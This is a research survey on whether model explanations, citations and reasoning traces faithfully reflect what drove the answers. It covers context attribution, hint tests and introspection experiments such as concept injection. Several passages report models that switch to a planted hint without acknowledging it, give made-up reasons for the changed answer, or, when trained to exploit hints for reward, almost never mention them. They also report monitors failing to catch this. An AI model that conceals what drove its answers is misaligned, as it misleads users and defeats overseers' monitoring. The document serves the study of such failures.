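Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the score for text-only models and argued that neither it nor the existing tests measure faithfulness. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind the answer. A typical test inserts words into the input and fails the explanation if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention those words. This compares the model's outputs with each other but doesn't examine the computation that produced them. A model could produce a matching answer and explanation through separate parts of its network, or a contradictory pair through the same parts. Consistency is necessary for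 faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

They also ran the existing tests on the same models and data and got widely different results. On one set of 100 problems, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model passed one test 65% of the time and another 1% of the time. GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, so it scored 100% on tests that a model passes by keeping its answer and 0% on tests that it passes by changing it. The tests therefore don't all measure the same thing, though one of them could still be a good measure. Also, the 65% is for explanations written after the answer, and the 1% is for explanations written before it.

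Parcalabescu and Frank discuss two attempts to make the tests finer. A later test by Siegel and colleagues compares the model's output probabilities before and after an edit, and one by Matton and colleagues compares the factors a model names with those an attribution method finds. Parcalabescu and Frank think both still measure self-consistency.

Another response is to look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* accepts that input and output alone can't reveal whether a citation is faithful. It finds the components that produce citations using activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. It reports that interventions on these components could restore missing citations. This is causal evidence about how the model writes a citation, but it doesn't by itself show that the cited document produced the answer.

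A third option is to claim only behavioural faithfulness, as Javadov and colleagues do. Someone can test whether an answer would stay the same if the page image were removed, without knowing which weights the model used.

CC-SHAP also makes the debatable assumption that a faithful explanation must use the inputs in roughly the same proportions as the answer. Suppose a model answers from the wording of the question and then truthfully writes, "I didn't need the picture, which shows an ordinary street." The model had to use the picture to describe the street, so an honest explanation could get a low score. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how large each contribution should be.

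### Which sentences an answer depended on

The same idea works for documents, with sentences or passages as the pieces. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sources that caused the model to write a statement (contributive attribution), which it distinguishes from sources that support the statement (corroborative attribution). If a report says that sales fell by 4% and the model writes that they rose by 4%, the misread sentence caused the claim, though no sentence supports it.

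The model first answers with the full document. ContextCite then deletes a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half, and measures the probability *p* that the model would now give to the same response. It repeats this with other selections and fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. A weight of 2 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e², or about 7.4.

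The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out, which deletes each sentence in turn, would have needed 98. Across three benchmarks and two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When a malicious instruction was planted in the context, ContextCite gave it the highest score more than 95% of the time.

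Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that a statement based on the model's training would be attributed to no part of the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) later cast doubt on this. It tested whether the scores of several methods, including ContextCite, could separate passages that supplied a fact from passages that repeated something the model had learned in training. Given a random passage of each kind, the scores ranked the two correctly about half the time, no better than chance. A high score can therefore be good evidence that the model relied on a passage, but not that the fact came from it. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training may still give "Berlin" a lower probability when someone deletes the sentence that confirms it.

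### Citations compared with influence

Removing documents can also test a model's citations. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It correctly said that both were American and cited exactly the two documents the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the two cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and a change in the citations alone counted as influence.

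*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied forecasting with a larger sample. It removed one news article at a time from prompts that asked a model for the probability of an event. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The true share may be lower, because each forecast was an average of only three runs, so some of the movements could be chance.

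Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterward. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations can't reflect how the system produced the answer. Citations written along with the answer can be faithful to that process, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Command R+, the model they tested, first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

When researchers planted a few words from an answer in an unrelated passage, Command R+ cited that passage 12% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan found almost the same rate, 10.8%, with a much smaller model on questions from the same dataset. Their control runs suggest that the planted words caused nearly all of these citations, because models cited an unrelated passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

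The studies found different rates of unfaithfulness for relevant passages that the answer had not cited, with 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for the smaller model. Looser scoring explains little of the gap, since counting a citation anywhere in the answer raises the 14.0% only to 17.8%. The models and prompts also differed. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the lower figure may overstate unfaithfulness, because a model that cites a passage once the words are in it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this was the better explanation.

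Layout can also affect citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026) compared 113 prose passages with bulleted versions that had the same words in the same order. Switching the layout had an estimated effect of 6.7 percentage points on citation credit, although it added no information that an answer could have used.

### Unnatural inputs, cost and duplicated content

All these methods give the model inputs it would rarely meet in practice, such as a question with half its words missing. Deleting a sentence can also leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to. The model may process these damaged inputs differently from intact ones. Hiding an image is especially risky because some models describe images they never received, so the score "without the image" may reflect an invented picture.

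The number of combinations doubles with each added piece, so researchers have to sample them or find shortcuts. Parcalabescu and Frank needed about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models. *TracLLM* (2025) notes that sampled Shapley values are less accurate with few samples and take a lot of computation with many, especially for long documents. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids repeated runs by storing a numerical representation of each token in the context and searching for the closest matches. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate every leave-one-out score at once.

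Computing Shapley values for whole input channels takes only four runs for two channels and eight for three. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate and robust than Shapley values. Duplicated content is a more serious problem than computation. Suppose a number appears in both the page image and the text layer, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 with neither and 0.9 with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each channel a score of zero, because the probability stays at 0.9 when only one is removed. Shapley values give each channel ½ (0.8 + 0) = 0.4. The equal scores correctly reflect that the channels are interchangeable, but they don't show which one the model read.

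## Hints in metadata and what the reasoning trace admits

Researchers can avoid the problem of duplicated content by planting a wrong answer in a single place, such as a metadata tag. If the model switches to that answer, it very probably used the tag. The researchers can then check for a mention of the tag in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer.

### The same question with and without a hint

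In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question and then receives the same question with a hint to a wrong option, such as a tag that gives the answer key as C. The hint counts as used only if the model switches to the hinted option. A judge reads the traces from only those cases and decides whether the model acknowledged the hint.

Some of these switches happen by chance, and in those cases the trace would not be expected to mention the hint, so counting them makes models look less open than they are. A simple correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and a total of 10 switch to the two other new options. Chance accounts for about 5 of the 30. If 15 traces mention the hint, the mention rate rises from 15/30 = 50% to 15/25 = 60%.

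METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this correction can be too small because chance switches don't spread evenly across the answer options. A model that has already ruled out two options will guess between the other two. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model first answered wrong, it answered 16 (31%) correctly on the second run.

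A better correction measures chance directly. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without, and calculated the total effect:

TE = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint).

If a model gives the hinted answer in eight of ten runs with the hint and two of ten without it, the hint's total effect is 0.6, so it accounts for at least six of those eight answers.

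### Tags and patterns

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used the paired design with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A metadata hint puts the answer inside XML tags, as in the example above. A visual pattern hint marks an option with no explanation. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava used a version in which black squares mark the correct option in four worked examples and then a randomly chosen option in the real question.

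According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39%. Further training that rewarded correct final answers increased acknowledgement modestly, but the gains soon levelled off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

METR reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 60% of the hints that gave someone's opinion, few of those in metadata, and none that revealed the grading code. But METR found that these rates were sensitive to small changes in how the prompt presented the hint, so they are not stable properties of the model.

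### Twelve newer tests of the same kind

Both models are now outdated. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions, and the five types of written hint changed 10,276 answers.

Young judged the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace depended on the hint. In the second, a program accepted any trace with telltale phrases such as "professor said", and three other models judged the rest.

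| Hint | Answers changed | Trace depends on the hint | Keywords, then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns for the professor's opinion differ by 43 points. Models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

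Young did not subtract chance switches, but a sixth hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, allows a rough estimate of their number. Only 186 of 5,976 answers switched to that option. If chance produced 186 of the switches for every hint, and no trace mentioned the hint in those cases, the first judge's rate would rise from 70% to 80% for metadata and from 36% to 50% for the supposed earlier answer. Chance could therefore explain some of the cases where the trace didn't mention the hint, but not all of them.

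Newer models acknowledged the hints they used more often than older models from the same company. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. The lowest rate was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

Comparing these figures with the 25% and 39% from 2025 does not show that models have become more open, because DeepSeek R1 itself went from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes this rise to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The wording of the hints and the choice of judge can thus matter more than whether the model is old or new.

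### Misleading text beside a sufficient picture

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues applied the design to VLMs. They used geometry problems in which the picture contained the whole question, so a model needed no other text. They then added a written hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 8 and 32 billion. They included only problems that a model usually solved without a hint.

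The hints shifted all four models towards the wrong answer, and a professor's opinion had more effect than the user's. The exception was a line of debugging output that indirectly revealed the answer. As text, it made most models switch to the hinted answer in fewer than 10% of problems. The same line had a clear effect when the researchers wrote it into the picture.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues then used another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, as a monitor to read the traces. In one test, they told it the hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, they told it nothing about a hint and asked whether the answer was based on the picture.

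| Type of model | Monitor that knows the hint | Monitor that asks about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Does worse, because the traces rarely mention the hint | Does better, because short traces show gaps in the reasoning |
| Trained to reason | Does better, because the traces often mention the hint | Does worse, because long traces seem to rest on the picture |

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The monitor that had the hint judged that the model had ignored it, because the hint never appeared in the trace. The other monitor detected that the answer did not follow from the picture.

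Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of 2√3 and checked it, but then chose 6 because a professor had said so. The monitor that checked for use of the picture still labelled the answer visually grounded, despite instructions to decide otherwise if a model abandoned what it had observed. The information was in the trace, so this was an error by the monitor, not an omission by the model. In a smaller check, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor, so a weak monitor probably doesn't explain the errors.

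The hints in these tests were mostly text. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, compared written hints with marks in the picture. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon and pointed it to a wrong answer. With marks alone, the model followed them in 44 of 50 scenes and mentioned them in four of those 44 traces. When they added a written hint pointing to the same wrong answer, the model followed the hints in 49 scenes. It mentioned the text in 40 of those traces and the marks in eight.

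A reader of those 40 traces would learn about the written hint but usually not about the marks, even though the marks alone were enough to change most answers. The traces can't show whether the model failed to notice the marks or noticed them but didn't mention them. The two hints also differed in how prominent they were and how easy they were to describe, so the result doesn't show that models always report text more readily than pictures.

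### Whether silence is unfaithful

The strongest evidence against traces comes from cases where a model gives a false reason instead of mentioning the hint. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly described a polygon as purple without a hint. With either hint, it described the same polygon as red and chose "red" without mentioning the hint. A reader of the trace would think the model had misread the colour, when the hint had changed its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that such rationales can mislead and are not sufficient explanations without further checks. They still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring.

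Zaman and Srivastava reply that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across a large network. If a model omits the hint only for brevity, repeated sampling should produce some traces that include it. They sampled up to 128 traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would include the hint.

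When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90% with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, adding traces barely raised it for any of the three models, but Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, mentioned these hints more often as the number of traces grew.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of its traces, someone who reads a single trace will miss the hint nine times out of ten, but the probability that at least one of 16 independent traces mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

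Their second argument concerns the trace's role in producing the answer. They took a trace that the model had written with the hint but that did not mention it, and gave it to the model with the original, unhinted question. If *x* is that question, *c* the original trace and *c*ₕ the trace written with the hint, the indirect effect is the average of

P(hinted answer | *x*, *c*ₕ) − P(hinted answer | *x*, *c*).

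When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect that passed through the trace was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The trace therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not merely a justification written afterwards. When the hint was in metadata, the effect that bypassed the trace was generally larger.

This is good evidence that a trace that doesn't mention the hint can still contain real reasoning, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which input the model used, because a trace can steer the model towards the hinted answer without mentioning the tag. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the paired test is a useful measure of what models report, but object to treating it as a measure of faithfulness. Their own results also depend on an unreliable judge. Only 36% of the traces it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, although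 the main findings held in an analysis limited to traces without any words from the hint.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models could not solve, and used clues that took several steps to decode. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, it found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. OpenAI's o3, given the traces but not the clues, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others. An alarm is therefore about 26 times as likely when a model has used a clue as when it has not.

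These results come from unusual conditions, because METR's prompts pushed the models to use the clues, and the runs with and without clues used different prompts. The reassuring result for complex clues is also weak evidence about metadata, because a model can read an author's name or an answer in a tag without intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write anything down. METR found that models' acknowledgment rates were often low for clues this simple, although o3 still detected their use 99% of the time on average.

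### How much a mention or an omission shows

If a model correctly states that the metadata give the answer as C, that is strong evidence that the model received the metadata, because the statement includes a specific detail from them. A vague mention of metadata is weaker evidence, since models have also described images that were missing.

A model's failure to mention a hint is stronger evidence that the hint didn't arrive if the model usually mentions hints. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests of three commercial models from 2026, with a written and a visual hint to the same wrong answer. On recoloured photographs, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned at least one of the hints in 40 of 49 traces and GPT-6 Luna in 4 of 48. If neither model ever mentions a hint that isn't there, the likelihood ratio of an omission, with hints present versus absent, is 9/49 = 0.18 for Claude and 44/48 =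 0.92 for GPT. An omission by GPT-6 Luna is therefore almost no evidence about whether the hints arrived.

A mention of a hint is much weaker evidence that the model relied on it, because a model may mention a hint in order to reject it, as o3 did with the false coordinates for Bangkok. The table shows how often the commercial models mentioned a hint when they followed it and when they did not.

| Model and task | Mentioned when followed | Mentioned when not followed |
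|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, polygons | 13 of 15 | 15 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, polygons | 20 of 20 | 17 of 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna, polygons | 6 of 12 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, comparing pictures | 15 of 19 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, comparing pictures | 0 of 19 | 0 of 3 |

On the polygons, a mention of the hint in the trace has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 for Claude, 1.3 for Gemini and 2.75 for GPT as evidence that the model followed the hint. An omission is more informative for Claude, with a ratio of 0.47, and all five Gemini traces that omitted the hint came from scenes where Gemini had not followed it. But GPT-6 Luna didn't mention the hint in any of the 22 picture comparisons and followed it in 19 of them. The counts are small, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not record whether the model accepted or rejected the hint when its trace mentioned it.

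An explicit statement that the model followed a hint should be better evidence of reliance than a bare mention, but it can also be wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking wrote that the user had instructed it to follow the professor, although the hint only reported the professor's opinion. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) checks such statements by comparing what the model writes about an added picture in its trace with the picture's measured effect. One of its categories is for traces in which the model calls the picture relevant when it had no sizeable effect. When the prompt directed Gemini 3.1 Pro to look at the picture, the model mentioned it in 96.5% of traces where the picture had an effect and 97.2% of traces where it did not. A mention therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.99, which makes it worthless as evidence of reliance.

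Asking models to disclose hints doesn't reliably help. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told four open models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any hints. Across 12 comparisons, the share of scenes in which a model followed a hint without acknowledging it fell in four, rose in five and stayed the same in three.

Users often see only the final answer, where mentions of the hint are even rarer. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. So if that model's final answer doesn't mention a metadata hint, that is no evidence that the model didn't use it.

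## Experiments on introspection

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, often explain their behaviour with plausible reasons that had not influenced it. A shopper who takes the rightmost of several identical items out of habit might say they chose it for its quality. An observer could give the same explanation, because it comes from common beliefs about how people shop. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, urge the same caution about language models' self-reports.

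Researchers ask whether a model's report about itself contains anything an outsider could not infer. In a privileged-access test, a model passes if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence can.

For an uploaded file, introspection matters more for reporting whether the answer depended on the page images than for reporting whether the images arrived. Any capable model that received the same tokens could report their arrival, because that is a fact about the input, whereas dependence on the images is a fact about the model that gave the answer.

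### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim that language models can introspect. Under its definition, a model M1 introspects when it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, M2, does not, even when M2 is given M1's training data.

In one task, M1 must predict, without writing out any reasoning, whether it would continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 with an even or an odd number. The researchers then give M1 the sequence in a separate run and compare the result with its prediction. They ask about a property of the output because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by continuing the sequence.

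Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the main test, they trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. However, models struggled to predict properties of their own long outputs, such as stories.

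GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage simply because it is a different kind of model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, note that similar models generally predict each other better, and that every model is most similar to itself. They therefore included very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, such as versions of OLMo that differ only in their random initial weights.

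They measured each model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, in two ways. The direct measure is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is grammatical or better English. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they match its twin's.

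Two experiments, one on grammar and one on predicting words, found no privileged access. In the grammar experiment, all the models did better than chance whether judged by their stated preferences or by their probabilities, but the two methods agreed only weakly (Cohen's κ was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's stated preferences tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of a nearly identical model.

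The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But Binder and colleagues didn't use a near-twin of the predicted model as M2, so the 17-point advantage could reflect similarity rather than privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models have privileged access without special training, though success does not transfer easily between models or tasks.

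### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) had presented this work the previous October. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
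2. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining vector, *v*, roughly represents bread.
3. Give the model an unrelated prompt and add a multiple of *v* to its activations at one layer: *h* ← *h* + α*v*.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt does not mention the injected concept, such as bread, so a correct answer has to depend on the changed activations. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injection before using the word for it. If the word came first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

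| Models | Successes | False positives without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% at the best layer and strength | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | Lower | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to refuse less | Varied | Sometimes high |
| Base models, before assistant training | No higher than the false-positive rate | Fairly high |

By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate for Opus 4.1 could be as high as 3%. The model is therefore at least about seven times (0.20 / 0.03) as likely to claim to detect an injection when there is one as when there isn't. A denial is much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 if the model denied the injection in all of the other 80% of trials.

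The results also depend on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of runs without an injected concept and 42% of runs with one. Only two of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

To test whether the vectors make models more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the correct answer was no. Injection did not increase the number of yeses. Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the main test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), telling the model that half of the trials would contain an injection. They too found moderate detection rates without false positives, and they attribute the ability mostly to post-training.

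*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could notice that a concept had been injected without reliably naming it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. The false positives in Lindsey's study were similar, with one version of Opus 4 most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

### Thoughts, text and words the model did not choose

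Lindsey's next experiment comes closer to separating input channels. He gave the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, into the activations for that sentence. He asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. A judge matched the reply about the word to one of ten words, so chance was 10%. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly.

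Every Claude model answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could therefore report the injected concept without mistaking it for part of the text. The task resembles the earlier tests with mismatched captions, because the question specifies which source to report. Nobody asked the models to trace a word already in an answer back to its source. The result also depended on the prompt, since the Opus models did much worse without the phrase "Answer immediately".

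In another experiment, the model had to identify where a word came from. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically answered, correctly, that they had not, and called the word an accident.

When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 disowned the word much less often. Instead, it said that it had chosen "bread" and gave a made-up reason. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting the bread concept after the forced reply.

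The transcript before the question was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. That meets the privileged-access condition, but the answer was wrong, because Lindsey had written the word. So a model can use its internal state to name a source and still name the wrong one.

### What the models may be detecting

In the basic injection test, "something was injected" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. These trials changed the text without directly changing the activations. Of the known tests, this one comes closest to asking a model which channel something came through.

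When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, but they also labelled many of the prompted obsessions as injections, perhaps because that was the closest answer available. A fairer test added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

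These models misidentified the source even though their prompt contained the sentence about the obsession. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. They don't claim that models can't introspect, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard an injection is to find. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model answered. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

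| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The injection leaves a trace that even a simple classifier can detect, so a model can find it without broad access to its own processing. The vectors in this test were also very strong, four times as long as a typical activation. The model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

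The same may be true of input channels. Since a linear probe can separate image tokens from text tokens, a model could learn to report which kind it received without much other information about itself. But in the second row of the table, the information was available and the model's answers did not reflect it at all. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a model's own account is reliable.

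Singh and colleagues also re-examined a claim about the origin of models' answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models documents that contradicted their knowledge, such as a text saying that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer was represented inside the model and sorted these strengths into three groups. The model then had to predict the group from labelled examples. Llama 3 70B predicted correctly 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% of the time for the document's answer.

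A linear probe that received only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. It had no access to the rest of the prompt or to the conflict inside the model. The probe seems to have had more training examples than the 30 in Llama's prompt, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, the probe could predict the labels from the names alone, so the model's score does not demonstrate privileged access.

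### Rules that models state and break

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested self-reports about a much simpler decision. They coloured between 0% and 100% of the object in each line drawing and asked VLMs what colour the object was. They also asked what share of the object's pixels must be red for it to count as red. A colour answer was faithful if it followed the model's own threshold.

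GPT-5-mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strong usual colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as mostly white and then called it red. Its estimates of coverage were close to the true values, so misjudging the amount of colour does not explain the violations.

When the researchers added no colour to the picture, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects. Claude Opus 4.6 and people never did. Since the question asked about the object "in the image", the four models that named colours were presenting what they knew about apples or strawberries as though it were visible.

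The comparison with people is less clear. Participants who stated their rule first gave an average threshold of 60% but switched at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. The overestimates they cite are only 10% to 20%, so this tendency may not explain the whole gap.

Comparing objects with plain shapes, which have no usual colour, gives better evidence. Among drawings matched for non-white area, models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colour than for shapes. The drop ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. People showed no such drop.

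The rules also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones. It seems to have made up a rule for each picture rather than reporting a fixed one.

### Why explanations can still help

Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations helped an observer predict their answers to similar cases. Explanations can help in this way even when models break the rules they state. Suppose a model says that it calls an object red at 50% coverage or more but actually does so from 40%, and the test pictures are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The model breaks its rule for every picture between 40% and 50%. An observer who applies the stated rule is still right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for one who always guesses "red", so the explanation removes three-quarters of the errors.

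In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations removed 42.8% of the observers' errors on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. The diabetes cases consist of a few stated features, so an explanation that names the important one is useful. In a moral dilemma, learned preferences may conflict with the stated principle, much as an apple's usual colour conflicts with a stated threshold.

Mayne and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which also serves as a test of privileged access. The models' own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the observers' errors. The advantage also appeared for Gemma 3, which has no separate reasoning trace to draw on.

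However, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the model family, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to other models. Song and colleagues' objection also applies, because Mayne and colleagues took these explanations only from other model families. A nearly identical model might have explained the answers equally well, in which case the remaining advantage would come from the explainer's similarity to the model that answered.

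### Training models to report their states

Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using random weights for different features. The models could then report the weights, and further training made their reports more accurate. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored these weights as facts about themselves, without monitoring any current computation. Stored facts would not be enough to identify a file's input channels, because these can change from one upload to the next.

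A model trained to report on its internal states can also learn the wrong cue. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B labelled examples in its prompt and asked it to predict labels derived from its own activations. It did well, but the labels also corresponded to the text's meaning. When Singh and colleagues used labels that did not, accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that training on direct interventions makes reports depend less on such correlated information.

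Another approach is to have a second model read the activations. Lindsey describes methods that copy activations from one prompt into another containing a request to explain or summarise them. Karvonen and colleagues train a separate language model, which they call an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The model under study then doesn't have to describe itself, but this approach requires access to its activations, which users of commercial products don't have.

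No known study has tested any of these methods on input channels. Researchers could train a model to classify passages by whether they arrived as characters, as a picture or as both. The test would need fonts, layouts and document types that were not in the training data, because the model might have learned only that neat paragraphs usually arrive as characters.

Binder and colleagues' method would need little change to test whether a model can report its reliance on the page image. Researchers could remove the image from thousands of requests, record which answers changed, and train the model to predict those changes. They would also train a similar model on the same records. If the second model predicted the changes equally well, the first model's reports could still be useful to someone checking a document, but they would not be evidence of introspection.
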